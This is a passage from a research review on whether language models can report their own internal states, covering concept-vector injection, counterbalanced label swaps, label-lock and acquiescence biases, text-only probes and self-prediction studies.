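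The researchers found 32 heads in the middle layers of each model, which they call gate heads, that affect whether the model reports a position or says "none". Giving the gate heads their values from a run without an injection raised "none" answers on injected trials from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. One or two router heads in a later layer mainly affect which position the model reports. When the gate heads had values from an injection at one position and the router heads had values from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position on about 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3% to 5%.

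When the router heads had values from an injected run and the gate heads had values from a run without injection, the models still said "none" on 54% to 76% of trials. Information about the injected position was therefore not enough to produce the corresponding label, which suggests that the position doesn't simply push the model toward that label.

The researchers then left the injection in place and forced the router heads to attend to a different candidate. With shuffled labels, Qwen gave the new position's label on 58% to 76% of trials, and Llama on 68% to 83%. The heads seem to select a position in the text, and the model then gives whatever label belongs to that position. We would expect this if the answer follows the current mapping rather than a stored link between a position and a word. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, which gave the new position's label on only 20% to 43% of trials.

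The researchers chose the heads using only ordered digits, but the same heads had similar effects with letters, number words and shuffled labels. The effects therefore don't depend on particular digit tokens.

However, "none" kept its meaning throughout, so the experiments can't show whether the gate heads respond to a detected change or only make the word "none" more or less likely.

### Labels learned from injected examples

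A model can also learn what the labels mean from examples of its own altered states. In one experiment, researchers gave five open models a conversation and injected a concept vector during each user message, at one of three strengths. The replies already in the conversation correctly labeled each injection "low", "medium" or "high". Each model then had to label a new injection.

With enough examples, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B labelled injection strength almost perfectly. They also generalised to strengths that weren't in the examples, and their answers changed from "low" through "medium" to "high" as the injection got stronger. The concepts varied, so a link between one concept and one label can't explain this. But the labels kept their usual order, so a stronger vector might favour "high" because of the word's ordinary meaning. The researchers describe no version in which "low" stood for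 the strongest injections.

The same researchers asked models to add two numbers, but to double the result if they sensed a particular injected emotion, such as anger. They also injected other concepts as distractors, which were supposed to leave the sum unchanged. Responses in this test are harder to explain by word association, because an anger vector has no natural connection with a number like 84 and the correct answer changes with every problem.

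Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B learned to double the sum when the emotion named in the instructions was present, while Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B almost never did. Gemma did much better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear and disgust. These results show that some models can use an injected concept to choose between two computations, so the injection does more than make a related word more likely. They don't show that the models recognise the concept as injected, because a match between the vector and the emotion word in the instructions could be enough to produce the result. Reversing the rule, so that the model doubles the sum unless the emotion is present, would show whether the injection itself makes doubling more likely.

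### Swapping X and Y in judgements of visible answers

The clearest example of fully reversed neutral labels comes from *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026). Lu examined whether signals in a model's activations that seem to track correct answers instead track the answers the model believes are correct. As a check on the wording, Lu asked four open models to judge each answer to a test question twice, with X meaning "correct" and Y "incorrect" in one prompt and the reverse in the other.

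The experimenter inserted the answers to be judged, which came from a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of questions about common misconceptions. After Lu converted the two margins back to their meanings, the rank correlation between them was 0.92 to 0.98 for every combination of model and test. When both prompts produced confident judgements, these agreed in 93% to 100% of cases.

The correlations are less decisive than they look. If s now stands for how correct the model finds an answer, the margin in favour of "correct" rises with s at a rate of br + bw under one mapping and br − bw under the other. When br > |bw|, both margins rank the answers in the same order. A model with br = 1 and bw = 0.5 could have a rank correlation of 1 even though its judgements were three times as sensitive to s under one mapping as under the other. A constant preference for X wouldn't lower the correlation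 either. Agreement between confident judgements is more useful, but it leaves out cases where a preference for one letter made either judgement uncertain.

Lu averaged the two converted margins before classifying the answers. This removes b0 and bw but not bm, which here is a general tendency to call answers correct. Switching from "yes" and "no" to the letters seems to have affected that tendency or the models' confidence. On the knowledge test, OLMo 3 7B confidently accepted 128 wrong answers with "yes" and "no" and 857 with the letters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the count fell from 189 to 32. Two reversed mappings can therefore agree closely with each other and still give different results from the original question.

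These judgements show that models with 7 to 14 billion parameters can follow a reversed X/Y rule. If one of these models failed a similar swap on a self-report question, difficulty with the labels would therefore be a less convincing explanation. The judgements don't show access to an internal state, because the question and the answer are both visible.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to combine injected and sham trials with two neutral labels whose meanings the experimenter reverses, and none appears to reveal such a reversal only after the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reveal their numbers late, but print each one beside a concept word. Ferrara also used lettered options in some tests, with each letter standing for a named state, but found no reports of pain beyond what could be inferred from the model's own text.

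The tests on 14 open models did reverse "yes" and "no" by also asking whether a trial was a control trial with no injection. Results varied widely between models, and the starting margins largely predicted how far the answers shifted. Nobody appears to have measured br and bw separately with neutral labels for the basic question of whether someone has altered the model's activations, and much of the evidence on that question still depends on "yes", "no" and "none".

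## When swapping the labels breaks the measurement

The missing experiment will probably produce some scores near 50%. A model with no information about its state would score near 50%, but several problems that swapping the labels hides or creates would also produce that score.

### A locked model can look undecided

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness. None of the dilemmas had a correct answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, and the two options traded letters on half of the trials. Won and colleagues then measured how firmly a model took sides:

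index = average over dilemmas of 2·|P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers that favour one value. The index is 1 if a model always makes the same choice on a dilemma and 0 if it splits its answers evenly.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 trials in each option order. It therefore chose each value 20 times, and P was 0.50, as it would be for a model that favored neither. Claude Fable 5 usually switched letters when the options were swapped, and chose the same value 93% of the time.

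DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same majority letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. Its index was 0.06, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for neutrality. Opus did the same on 11 dilemmas, and its overall index was 0.34. On the other seven its index was 0.62, so it had fairly clear preferences where it responded to the content.

The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, 39% through the API with reasoning off, and 22% through the API with reasoning on. Reasoning was also off in the command-line program, so it can't explain the larger drop, from 61% to 39%, although Won and colleagues present the three conditions as steps toward access that permits more reasoning. The program's hidden instructions may be the cause. Even at the maximum setting, Opus reasoned before only 18%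 of its answers.

More reasoning has a drawback as a remedy in a self-report test. A model that writes before answering can read its own text, so its report may fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

The two orders will sometimes have the same majority letter by chance. If a model picks letters at random, a set of 20 answers has a majority for A 41.2% of the time, a majority for B equally often, and a tie otherwise. The probability that both orders have the same majority letter is then 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Opus's original 11 matches are unlikely to be chance, but Claude Sonnet 5's 9 could be. The 4 that remained for Opus with reasoning enabled are no evidence that it locks onto a letter.

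These were choices between values, not reports of internal states, but the same averaging arithmetic applies to both. A self-report test also gives the experimenter more information, because half of the trials have an injection. The table shows the answers each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| | Injected, X means "altered" | Injected, Y means "altered" | Sham, X means "altered" | Sham, Y means "altered" |
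|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct report | X | Y | Y | X |
| Label lock | X | X | X | X |
| Word association | X | X | Y | Y |
| Always claims the state | X | Y | X | Y |

Won and colleagues could count a dilemma as locked whenever the majority letter stayed the same after the swap. That would be misleading here, because a model answering by word association also gives the same label when only the mapping changes. A locked model differs only in giving that label on sham trials too. The lock rate should therefore be the share of matched sets of four trials, one from each column, in which the model gives the same label on all four. Random answers would do this in 2 of 16 sets, or 12.5%.

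Reporting accuracy separately for each mapping helps expose word association, but it doesn't expose a lock on one label, which scores 50% under both mappings. Researchers should also report the share of X answers in each of the four conditions, and the lock rate alongside the rate expected by chance.

### Partial locks, refusals and the order of the labels

Language models that judge text often show a partial lock, choosing the same position for some pairs even after the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to name a winner, they picked the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs.

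A model may also lock onto a label only when the answer is unclear. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), models compared two responses on several criteria. When the criteria settled which response was better, the models chose correctly every time, regardless of how the responses were labeled. When the criteria conflicted, five models picked the same response in both orders on only 5% to 13% of pairs, and the others never did. Perfect use of the labels on an easy question is therefore weak evidence that a model will use them properly on a question about its activations.

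In that test, Mistral Small 24B named the response that won on most criteria only when that response was labeled A, and otherwise named no winner. It chose that response 119 times in one order and 129 times in the other, but never in both orders for the same pair. A count of repeated letters would miss this preference for A. An "unsure" option in a self-report test could hide a label preference in the same way.

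Pooled bias scores have a similar weakness. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), such a score for a multiple-choice test combines how often answers change when the options are reordered with how unevenly those changing answers are spread across the options. A low score may mean that few answers changed, or that many changed in directions that cancelled out.

The scoring program can create an apparent lock. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged on 26 of its 40 answers to one of Won and colleagues' dilemmas, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". An early version of their program extracted a letter from such replies, which made the dilemma look locked. The lock disappeared once they counted only replies that began with A or B. Models may well refuse more often when the question is about their own internal states, so results should report refusals separately.

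A preference for a letter can also be hard to tell from a preference for a place in the prompt. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a multiple-choice test where each letter always appeared in the same position. The same problem arises in a sentence that states a mapping. An experimenter can reverse "X means altered, Y means unaltered" in two ways:

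- "Y means altered, X means unaltered" keeps "altered" first. A preference for whichever label comes first then goes into bm, and looks like a standing tendency to claim the state.
- "X means unaltered, Y means altered" keeps X first. The same preference then goes into b0, and looks like a preference for X.

Neither version biases br if the numbers of injected and sham trials are equal, but using both is the only way to tell what b0 and bm represent. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026), reversing the order of the labels changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of classifications of visible text, depending on the model, with GPT-5.4 the least affected.

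### When a model can't hold the mapping

A model that reads its state correctly will still fail if it can't keep track of what the labels mean. Jerry Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that this ability depends on model size. They gave models examples with the labels swapped, such as positive reviews marked "negative". Large models tended to follow the examples, while small ones kept using the words' ordinary meanings.

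Gao and Gao measured the two influences separately in the experiment with a dozen labelled sentences, using four sizes of Qwen3. The table gives average margins for the correct label, in natural-log units. The last two columns split the margins for ordinary words into a part that follows the examples (the half-sum) and a part that follows the words' meanings (the half-difference).

| Model size (parameters) | Arbitrary labels | Natural words | Exchanged words | Follows examples | Follows word meaning |
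|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When the label words were swapped, the smallest model performed at chance because the influences of the examples and of the words' meanings cancelled out. Both influences grew with model size, but that of the examples grew faster, which reproduces Wei and colleagues' pattern within one family of models. Further training the 4-billion-parameter model into an assistant made both influences about 2.5 times larger but hardly changed their ratio, so the words' meanings still affected its answers.

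Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" avoid competition with word meaning, but they can also weaken the result. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the margin with arbitrary labels was 1.62, whereas the examples contributed 2.87 when the labels were ordinary words. Gao and Gao found that more attention heads help carry an ordinary word to the output than an invented one. A weak result with arbitrary labels may therefore partly reflect the model's weak use of the labels.

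Each label taught by example should also appear at least twice among the examples, though an experimenter can still invent new labels for each trial. When every label in the prompt appeared only once, the 4-billion-parameter model answered with one of them on just 10% of prompts. The attention heads that retrieve labels mostly attended to the start of the prompt rather than to the labels.

Models don't always follow a label mapping, even when the prompt states it outright. *SALSA* (2025) tested a model on whether one text follows from another. Accuracy was 85.5% when the prompt assigned Y to "follows" and N to "does not follow", and 44.7% when the labels were reversed. After fine-tuning, the model reached 94.0% with the reversed labels, so it could learn them but had not followed them from the prompt alone.

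An accuracy of 50% doesn't show whether a model followed the mapping half the time or lost track of it altogether. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models saw examples of film reviews with the sentiment labels inverted. Their answers matched the inverted labels on about 52% of new reviews in two datasets. Guessing between two labels would give nearly the same figure, so this result doesn't show that the models partly learned the inverted mapping.

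### A visible fact under the same mapping

The control task with an obvious fact about the text, such as whether the last sentence contains a number, can detect these failures. It can also correct the self-report score. Suppose, as before, that a model distinguishes its states with probability v and applies the mapping correctly with probability q, independently. If the control question is so easy that every error comes from the mapping, the control score estimates q. For a self-report score S,

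v = (S + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

A self-report score of 58% and a control score q of 60% give a corrected score v of 90%. But the correction becomes unstable as q approaches 50%. If the true q were 63%, v would be 81%, and if it were 57%, v would be an impossible 107%. An experimenter who gets a control score this low should find a mapping the model can follow before drawing any conclusion.

The correction also assumes that injection doesn't affect how well the model uses the labels. Injection can disrupt other computations, so the control task needs both injected and sham trials. The visible facts should also vary in difficulty, since a model may use the labels well on obvious facts but stick to one label on doubtful ones. Consistent with this, answers to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' control questions shifted far more when models were prone to get them wrong.

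*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a check of this kind on an ordinary task. Each correct answer had one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 70.3%. They then added a steering vector and split its effect on the label margin into a part that followed the assigned meaning and a part that stayed with the physical label.

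In Qwen, the part of the vector's effect that stayed with the label was −1.09, and the part that followed the meaning was −0.32. The vector pushed the model toward one arbitrary label, whatever it meant, more than three times as strongly as it pushed against the correct answer. This is a warning for self-report studies that an added vector can favor one label even when the labels were chosen to be neutral.

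The researchers repeated the analysis using only pairs that each model had solved under both mappings without steering. The part that followed the meaning became more negative in both models, so Llama's trouble with the labels couldn't explain why that part was negative. A self-report study can restrict its analysis in the same way if the experimenter selects trials by the answers to the control task. Selecting trials on which the self-report was correct under both mappings would guarantee the desired result.

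A model can understand the facts and still fail to turn them into the right response. Ackerman changed the story game so that the prompt stated explicitly what each character knew, and tested seven of the weakest models. Each model correctly answered a simple question about a container's real contents on at least 175 of 180 trials, but six of the seven still showed no consistent improvement at choosing the right action. A label test can include the same control by stating in the prompt whether the activations were altered and asking the model for the corresponding label.

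### Reversing the question instead of the labels

Psychologists often check for a tendency to agree by reversing the statement while keeping the answer scale the same. A questionnaire might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas someone who agrees with everything will agree with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 language models and compared them with 20,993 people who had answered the same 300-item personality questionnaire. Let θ be a respondent's trait, b a tendency toward one end of the scale, and c the scale's midpoint. Ignoring noise, the average answers are:

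- forward items: θ + b
- reversed items: 2c − θ + b

The trait θ equals c plus half the difference between the two averages, and the bias b equals half their sum minus c. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has θ = 3 and b = 1, so it does not lean either way on the trait but tends to choose high numbers.

Across people, the forward and reversed averages correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, as expected if people mostly differ in the traits themselves. Across models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Under Meyer and colleagues' assumptions, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. These percentages describe differences between respondents, not the share of any one model's answers that bias determines. The proprietary models were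 less biased than the open ones but still more biased than the average person.

Consistent answers can result from the bias. Models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on questionnaires and tasks with few or no reversed items, but near zero on balanced ones. Ten matching answers to ten similar questions about the same internal state are therefore poor evidence that a model's report is reliable.

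Reversing a statement, unlike reversing a label, changes what the model has to judge. The model may understand one statement better than the other, or one may have appeared more often in its training data. Meyer and colleagues also tried reversing the answer scale for every item, but this didn't remove the problem. They suggest reversing it for half the items, which would be closer to a counterbalanced label swap, but did not test this.

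Reversing the question controls for a bias that swapping labels misses, the tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. With a fixed question, part of this bias goes into br. If the experimenter instead asks "Has someone altered your activations?" on some trials and "Are your activations unaltered?" on others, the bias always favours "yes", so it goes into b0 and bw and does not affect br.

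Reversing the question and reversing the labels work best together. An experimenter can ask each version of the question with X meaning "yes" and with X meaning "no", on both injected and sham trials, which makes eight conditions. If the injection only pushes the model toward the letter X, neither reversal changes which letter it favors. If the injection pushes the model toward affirming, the favored letter changes when the labels are reversed but not when the question is. If the model is reporting correctly, reversing either one changes its answer to the other letter.

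*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) shows how easily such reversals lead to mistakes. Five models judged mostly legal texts in English, German and Polish. One prompt asked, for example, whether a clause was valid or void, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

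The English counts don't support that conclusion well. For the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral question. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. Pairing the "agree" and "disagree" questions avoids this mismatch. A model with no preference for either word should answer "no" to half the questions in the two sets combined, however it rates the texts.

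| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Difficulty with the word "disagree" could also contribute, so the table doesn't establish that the models tend to agree. It shows why researchers need to convert answers back to their meanings before comparing them across mappings.

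### Asking can change the state

Even a perfect reversal can't help if asking the question changes the state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and trained probes, which are directions in the activations, to measure how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the model's responses were. After each response, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate one of these states from 0 to 9.

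They read each probe during the response before the question, and again at the start of the model's answer. To isolate the effect of the question, they also read it at the start of the model's reply to the user's real next message. The rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to that reply. A question about the previous response's length, with no mention of internal states, moved it by the same amount, so the shift is not specific to introspective questions.

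The ratings followed the probe's reading after the question more closely than its reading before the question. A difference of one standard deviation in the earlier reading went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For the later reading, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The models evidently used this information, but mainly in the form it had once they were answering.

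The link may be stronger in the later reading partly because that reading was taken at the start of the answer, where the activations also produce the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may therefore partly measure the number the model is about to give. The ratings were also not very specific, since only 9 of the 32 were more closely related to their own probe than to any of the other three.

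The model keeps the activations stored before the question, so it could still use them when answering. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did so for these ratings. Afendulev and colleagues found that models did use stored activations when reporting where an answer had come from, so the result may not extend to every kind of self-report.

The two mappings in a label swap are different texts, so they may change the model's state by different amounts. If they do, the model could answer differently under "X means happy" and "Y means happy" and be accurate both times. An experimenter can test for this by reading the same probe before the question and at the start of the answer under each mapping, with a neutral question for comparison. If the readings at the start of the answer differ between mappings, the label margins no longer come from two reports of the same state.

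## Could the model work out the label from the text?

Swapping arbitrary labels doesn't expose a model that works out its state from the visible text, as any other reader might.

In the equation for the label margin, this kind of inference ends up in br. Suppose the text contains a cue t, which is +1 when the text suggests the first state and −1 when it suggests the second, and which matches the true state with probability p. A model that relies only on the cue has a margin of L = k·t·m, where k is how strongly the cue affects its answer. If the cue is equally reliable under both mappings, averaging over trials gives

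br = k(2p − 1) and bw = 0

With k = 2 and p = 0.9, br is 1.6. Anyone could have produced this result from the text alone, even though it looks like a strong report with no word association.

### Numeric labels for activations

This problem affects a method that researchers adapted from neurofeedback, in which people see a live readout of their own brain activity. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, tested whether Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models could learn to report a similar readout. They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. The test has five steps:

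1. The experimenter chooses a direction w in the activations at one layer. It can be the direction that best separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, or a principal component. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most across sentences, and later components account for less and less of the variation.
2. The model processes a sentence, and the experimenter averages its activations over all the tokens. If the average is h̄, the sentence's score is a = w·h̄.
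3. Sentences that score above the median get the label 1, and the rest get 0.
4. The prompt shows the model many sentences with their labels. It describes the label as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence", but doesn't explain how to calculate it.
5. The model sees a new sentence, and the experimenter compares the log-probabilities of "1" and "0".

Before every sentence, the user's message is only "Say something", so that it can't hint at the answer.

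Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples. It did best with the direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and better with early principal components than with later ones. A classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the model. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report their activations, but only along a small share of the possible directions.

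This method has the advantage of keeping the activations in their normal range, because it adds nothing to them. But that also means the sentence determines the score. The labels for the moral direction mostly match whether the sentence describes bad behaviour, so a person who had never seen the activations could learn to predict the labels from the examples, whichever way the 0s and 1s were assigned.

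### What the words alone reveal

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier, or probe, could learn the labels from the input embeddings alone. These are the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each token before the first layer processes it, so a word such as "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. The researchers averaged the embeddings over the sentence, which discards word order, so the probe could use little more than which words the sentence contained.

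They trained this probe on 100 to 400 labelled sentences and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B given the same number of examples in its prompt. The probe matched or exceeded the model's accuracy on the first principal component, and the results for other components were similar. For Llama 3.1 70B, the words predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly.

This shows that a model could get these scores without reading its later activations, but not that the models relied on the words, since a model that read its activations could have had the same accuracy.

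Singh and colleagues tried to remove the moral direction's connection with the text by randomly shuffling the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" among the sentences before training the classifier that defines the direction. The resulting direction has nothing to do with morality, but every sentence still has a score along it and therefore a label of 0 or 1. A model that could read its activations along any direction should be able to learn these labels too.

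Unlike counterbalancing, this shuffling creates a new state, one that has no obvious connection with the meaning of the text.

After the shuffling, accuracy fell from well above chance to near the majority-class baseline, the score a model would get by always giving the more common label. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 70B and a version of Qwen2.5 7B.

### A random direction may be too hard to learn

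The models may have failed because a direction fitted to random labels is hard to learn from examples, even with full access to the activations. A rough calculation shows how serious this problem could be. Suppose the activations vary equally and independently in D dimensions. A learner that can read them perfectly sees N labelled examples, and estimates the direction by adding up the activations of the sentences labelled 1 and subtracting those of the sentences labelled 0. The cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true direction is then about

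c = 1/√(1 + πD/2N)

and its accuracy on new sentences is 1 − arccos(c)/π. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With 500 examples, the learner would be right only about 59% of the time, despite having perfect access. If the activations varied in only 50 dimensions, it would be right 88% of the time.

Real models are somewhere in between, because a few directions account for much of the variation. There is no particular reason for a direction fitted to random labels to be one of them.

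Singh and colleagues addressed part of this objection after a reviewer pointed out that they had fewer samples than dimensions. They repeated the test with more examples, using a Qwen2.5 model with a long enough context window, and accuracy on the random direction remained low. The learner in the calculation would reach 71% with as many examples as dimensions, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

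A model could still fail the test because the direction is too faint. Ji-An and colleagues found that models did worse on components that account for less of the variation in the activations, even though a classifier could read those components. They treat this as a limit on what models can monitor, but it could also be a limit on what models can learn from examples in a prompt. In that case, a model might have access to a faint direction and still fail the test.

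Failure on a random direction therefore doesn't prove that models lack access to their activations. But it does weaken the original evidence, because the models succeeded when the text predicted the labels and failed when it didn't. Two changes would make the test fairer:

- The experimenter could use a text-only probe to predict each sentence's score, then label the sentence by whether its actual score is above or below the prediction. If the differences are large, this gives labels that the probe can't predict but that don't depend on a faint signal.
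- A classifier with access to all the activations could learn the same labels from the same number of examples. If it fails too, the model's failure says little about access.

### Which answer dominates the model's reasoning?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a state that should be harder to guess from the text. They gave models questions with a false suggestion. For example, they told a model that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. While the model reasons about its answer, its activations may represent either the correct answer, Nissan, or the suggested one, Fiat.

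To measure how strongly the activations in the original reasoning represent Nissan, the researchers copy them from one token and layer at a time into a separate run of the model. The copied activations replace those for the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the model continues the text. The researchers try this at several layers of the second run and count a success if any continuation mentions Nissan. The "belief dominance" of Nissan is the share of token-layer pairs in the original reasoning that produce a success.

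They then sorted the scores into low, middle and high, with the labels 1, 2 and 3. The model was given 30 labeled questions, ten for each level, and had to label new questions without being told what the numbers meant. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. When the labels stood for the dominance of the correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. When they stood for the dominance of the suggested answer, Llama was right 54% of the time and Gemma 42%.

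Singh and colleagues trained two probes, each on the input embeddings of only two names from each question. One used the subject and the suggested answer (for example, Infiniti QX and Fiat), and the other used the correct answer and the suggested one (Nissan and Fiat). Neither probe had any information about the rest of the prompt, including whether the suggestion came from an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each label.

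| Dominance score | Model's own report | Subject and suggested answer | Correct and suggested answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correct answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama, suggested answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma, correct answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma, suggested answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every row. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up on simple properties of the names, such as how common they are. A model may retain a well-known fact more firmly than an obscure one, and a reader could predict this without seeing any activations.

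However, the probes learned from 450 questions, while the models had only 30 examples. So the comparison shows that the names contain enough information to get these scores, but not that a text-only reader could learn to use that information from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues also didn't repeat the shuffled-label test on this task.

The timing of the task also casts doubt on whether the models read the state. The scores come from an earlier run in which the model reasoned about the question, usually for about 70 to 100 tokens. In the reporting test, the model gives the label straight after the question, before it has done the reasoning that the label describes. It can at best predict what its activations would be.

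Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran two checks on whether models were relying on the text. In one, the examples and the test questions used different kinds of suggestion, and accuracy fell from 47% to 45%. The models therefore weren't just learning which labels go with encyclopedias and which with Reddit, although the names could still have helped them.

In the other check, each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's on 356 questions where the two models' scores differed. This is better evidence, because a text-based rule that worked equally well for both models couldn't produce this result. But the researchers chose questions on which Gemma's scores were extreme and Llama's were moderate. A general habit of giving extreme or moderate labels might therefore have helped each model predict its own scores.

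### Can another model predict the answer as well?

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model that had learned the same facts about the first. The questions included "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model would answer "Togo", it should predict "o" when asked for the second character of its response. Asking about a character also makes word association a less likely explanation for correct predictions, because directly making "Togo" more likely wouldn't produce "o".

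The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new kinds of task, without letting them write out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable overall.

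More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Stored facts about the model's behaviour are also an unlikely explanation. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how it would now behave. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied only on stored facts, as in Morris and Plunkett's example of the risk-seeking model, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

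The researchers suggest that the model simulates its own response and then works out the property from it. This would give the model an advantage over an outside observer without requiring any second-order representation. It would also explain why models struggled with properties of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object to comparing two very different models. GPT-4o may be bad at predicting Llama because the two models behave differently, not because Llama can introspect. A fairer test would use an observer nearly identical to the model it predicts.

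They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in their random starting point. For each pair of sentences, they measured which one a model assigned the higher probability, and by how much. They also asked the model directly, for example which was the better English sentence, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. When a question showed both sentences, they asked it again with the sentences' numbers swapped and averaged the two margins. This average is the same half-sum that isolates br, so a preference for one number couldn't affect the result.

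Song and colleagues then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models more closely, but they didn't match its own probabilities any better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result. The models were accurate on the grammar questions, so a failure to understand the prompts can't fully explain these results.

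This null result is weaker evidence against access than it seems. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities plus unrelated noise, and correlate with those probabilities at r. If a second model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at ρ, the first model's answers will correlate with the second model's probabilities at rρ. In the grammar experiment, no correlation between answers and probabilities exceeded 0.25. With r = 0.25 and ρ = 0.95, the two correlations would be 0.25 and 0.24, and the difference would be hard to detect. The similarity between the models would also fully explain that difference, so a test for any advantage beyond it would find none, even though the first model was reporting its own probabilities.

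Song and colleagues found some evidence that the answers came from knowledge the models share. After they controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched the probabilities of models from other families slightly better than they matched its own. They acknowledge that larger, closed models might give different results.

Later studies disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves:

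- In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself.
- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model that saw a record of another model's past behaviour predicted it better than that model did from the same record. The average correlations were 0.28 and 0.19.
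- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations from different model families did, even when those other models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, had an advantage too.

The positive result comes from comparisons between different model families, so the objection about similarity applies to it as well.

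### Fixed text and text-only readers

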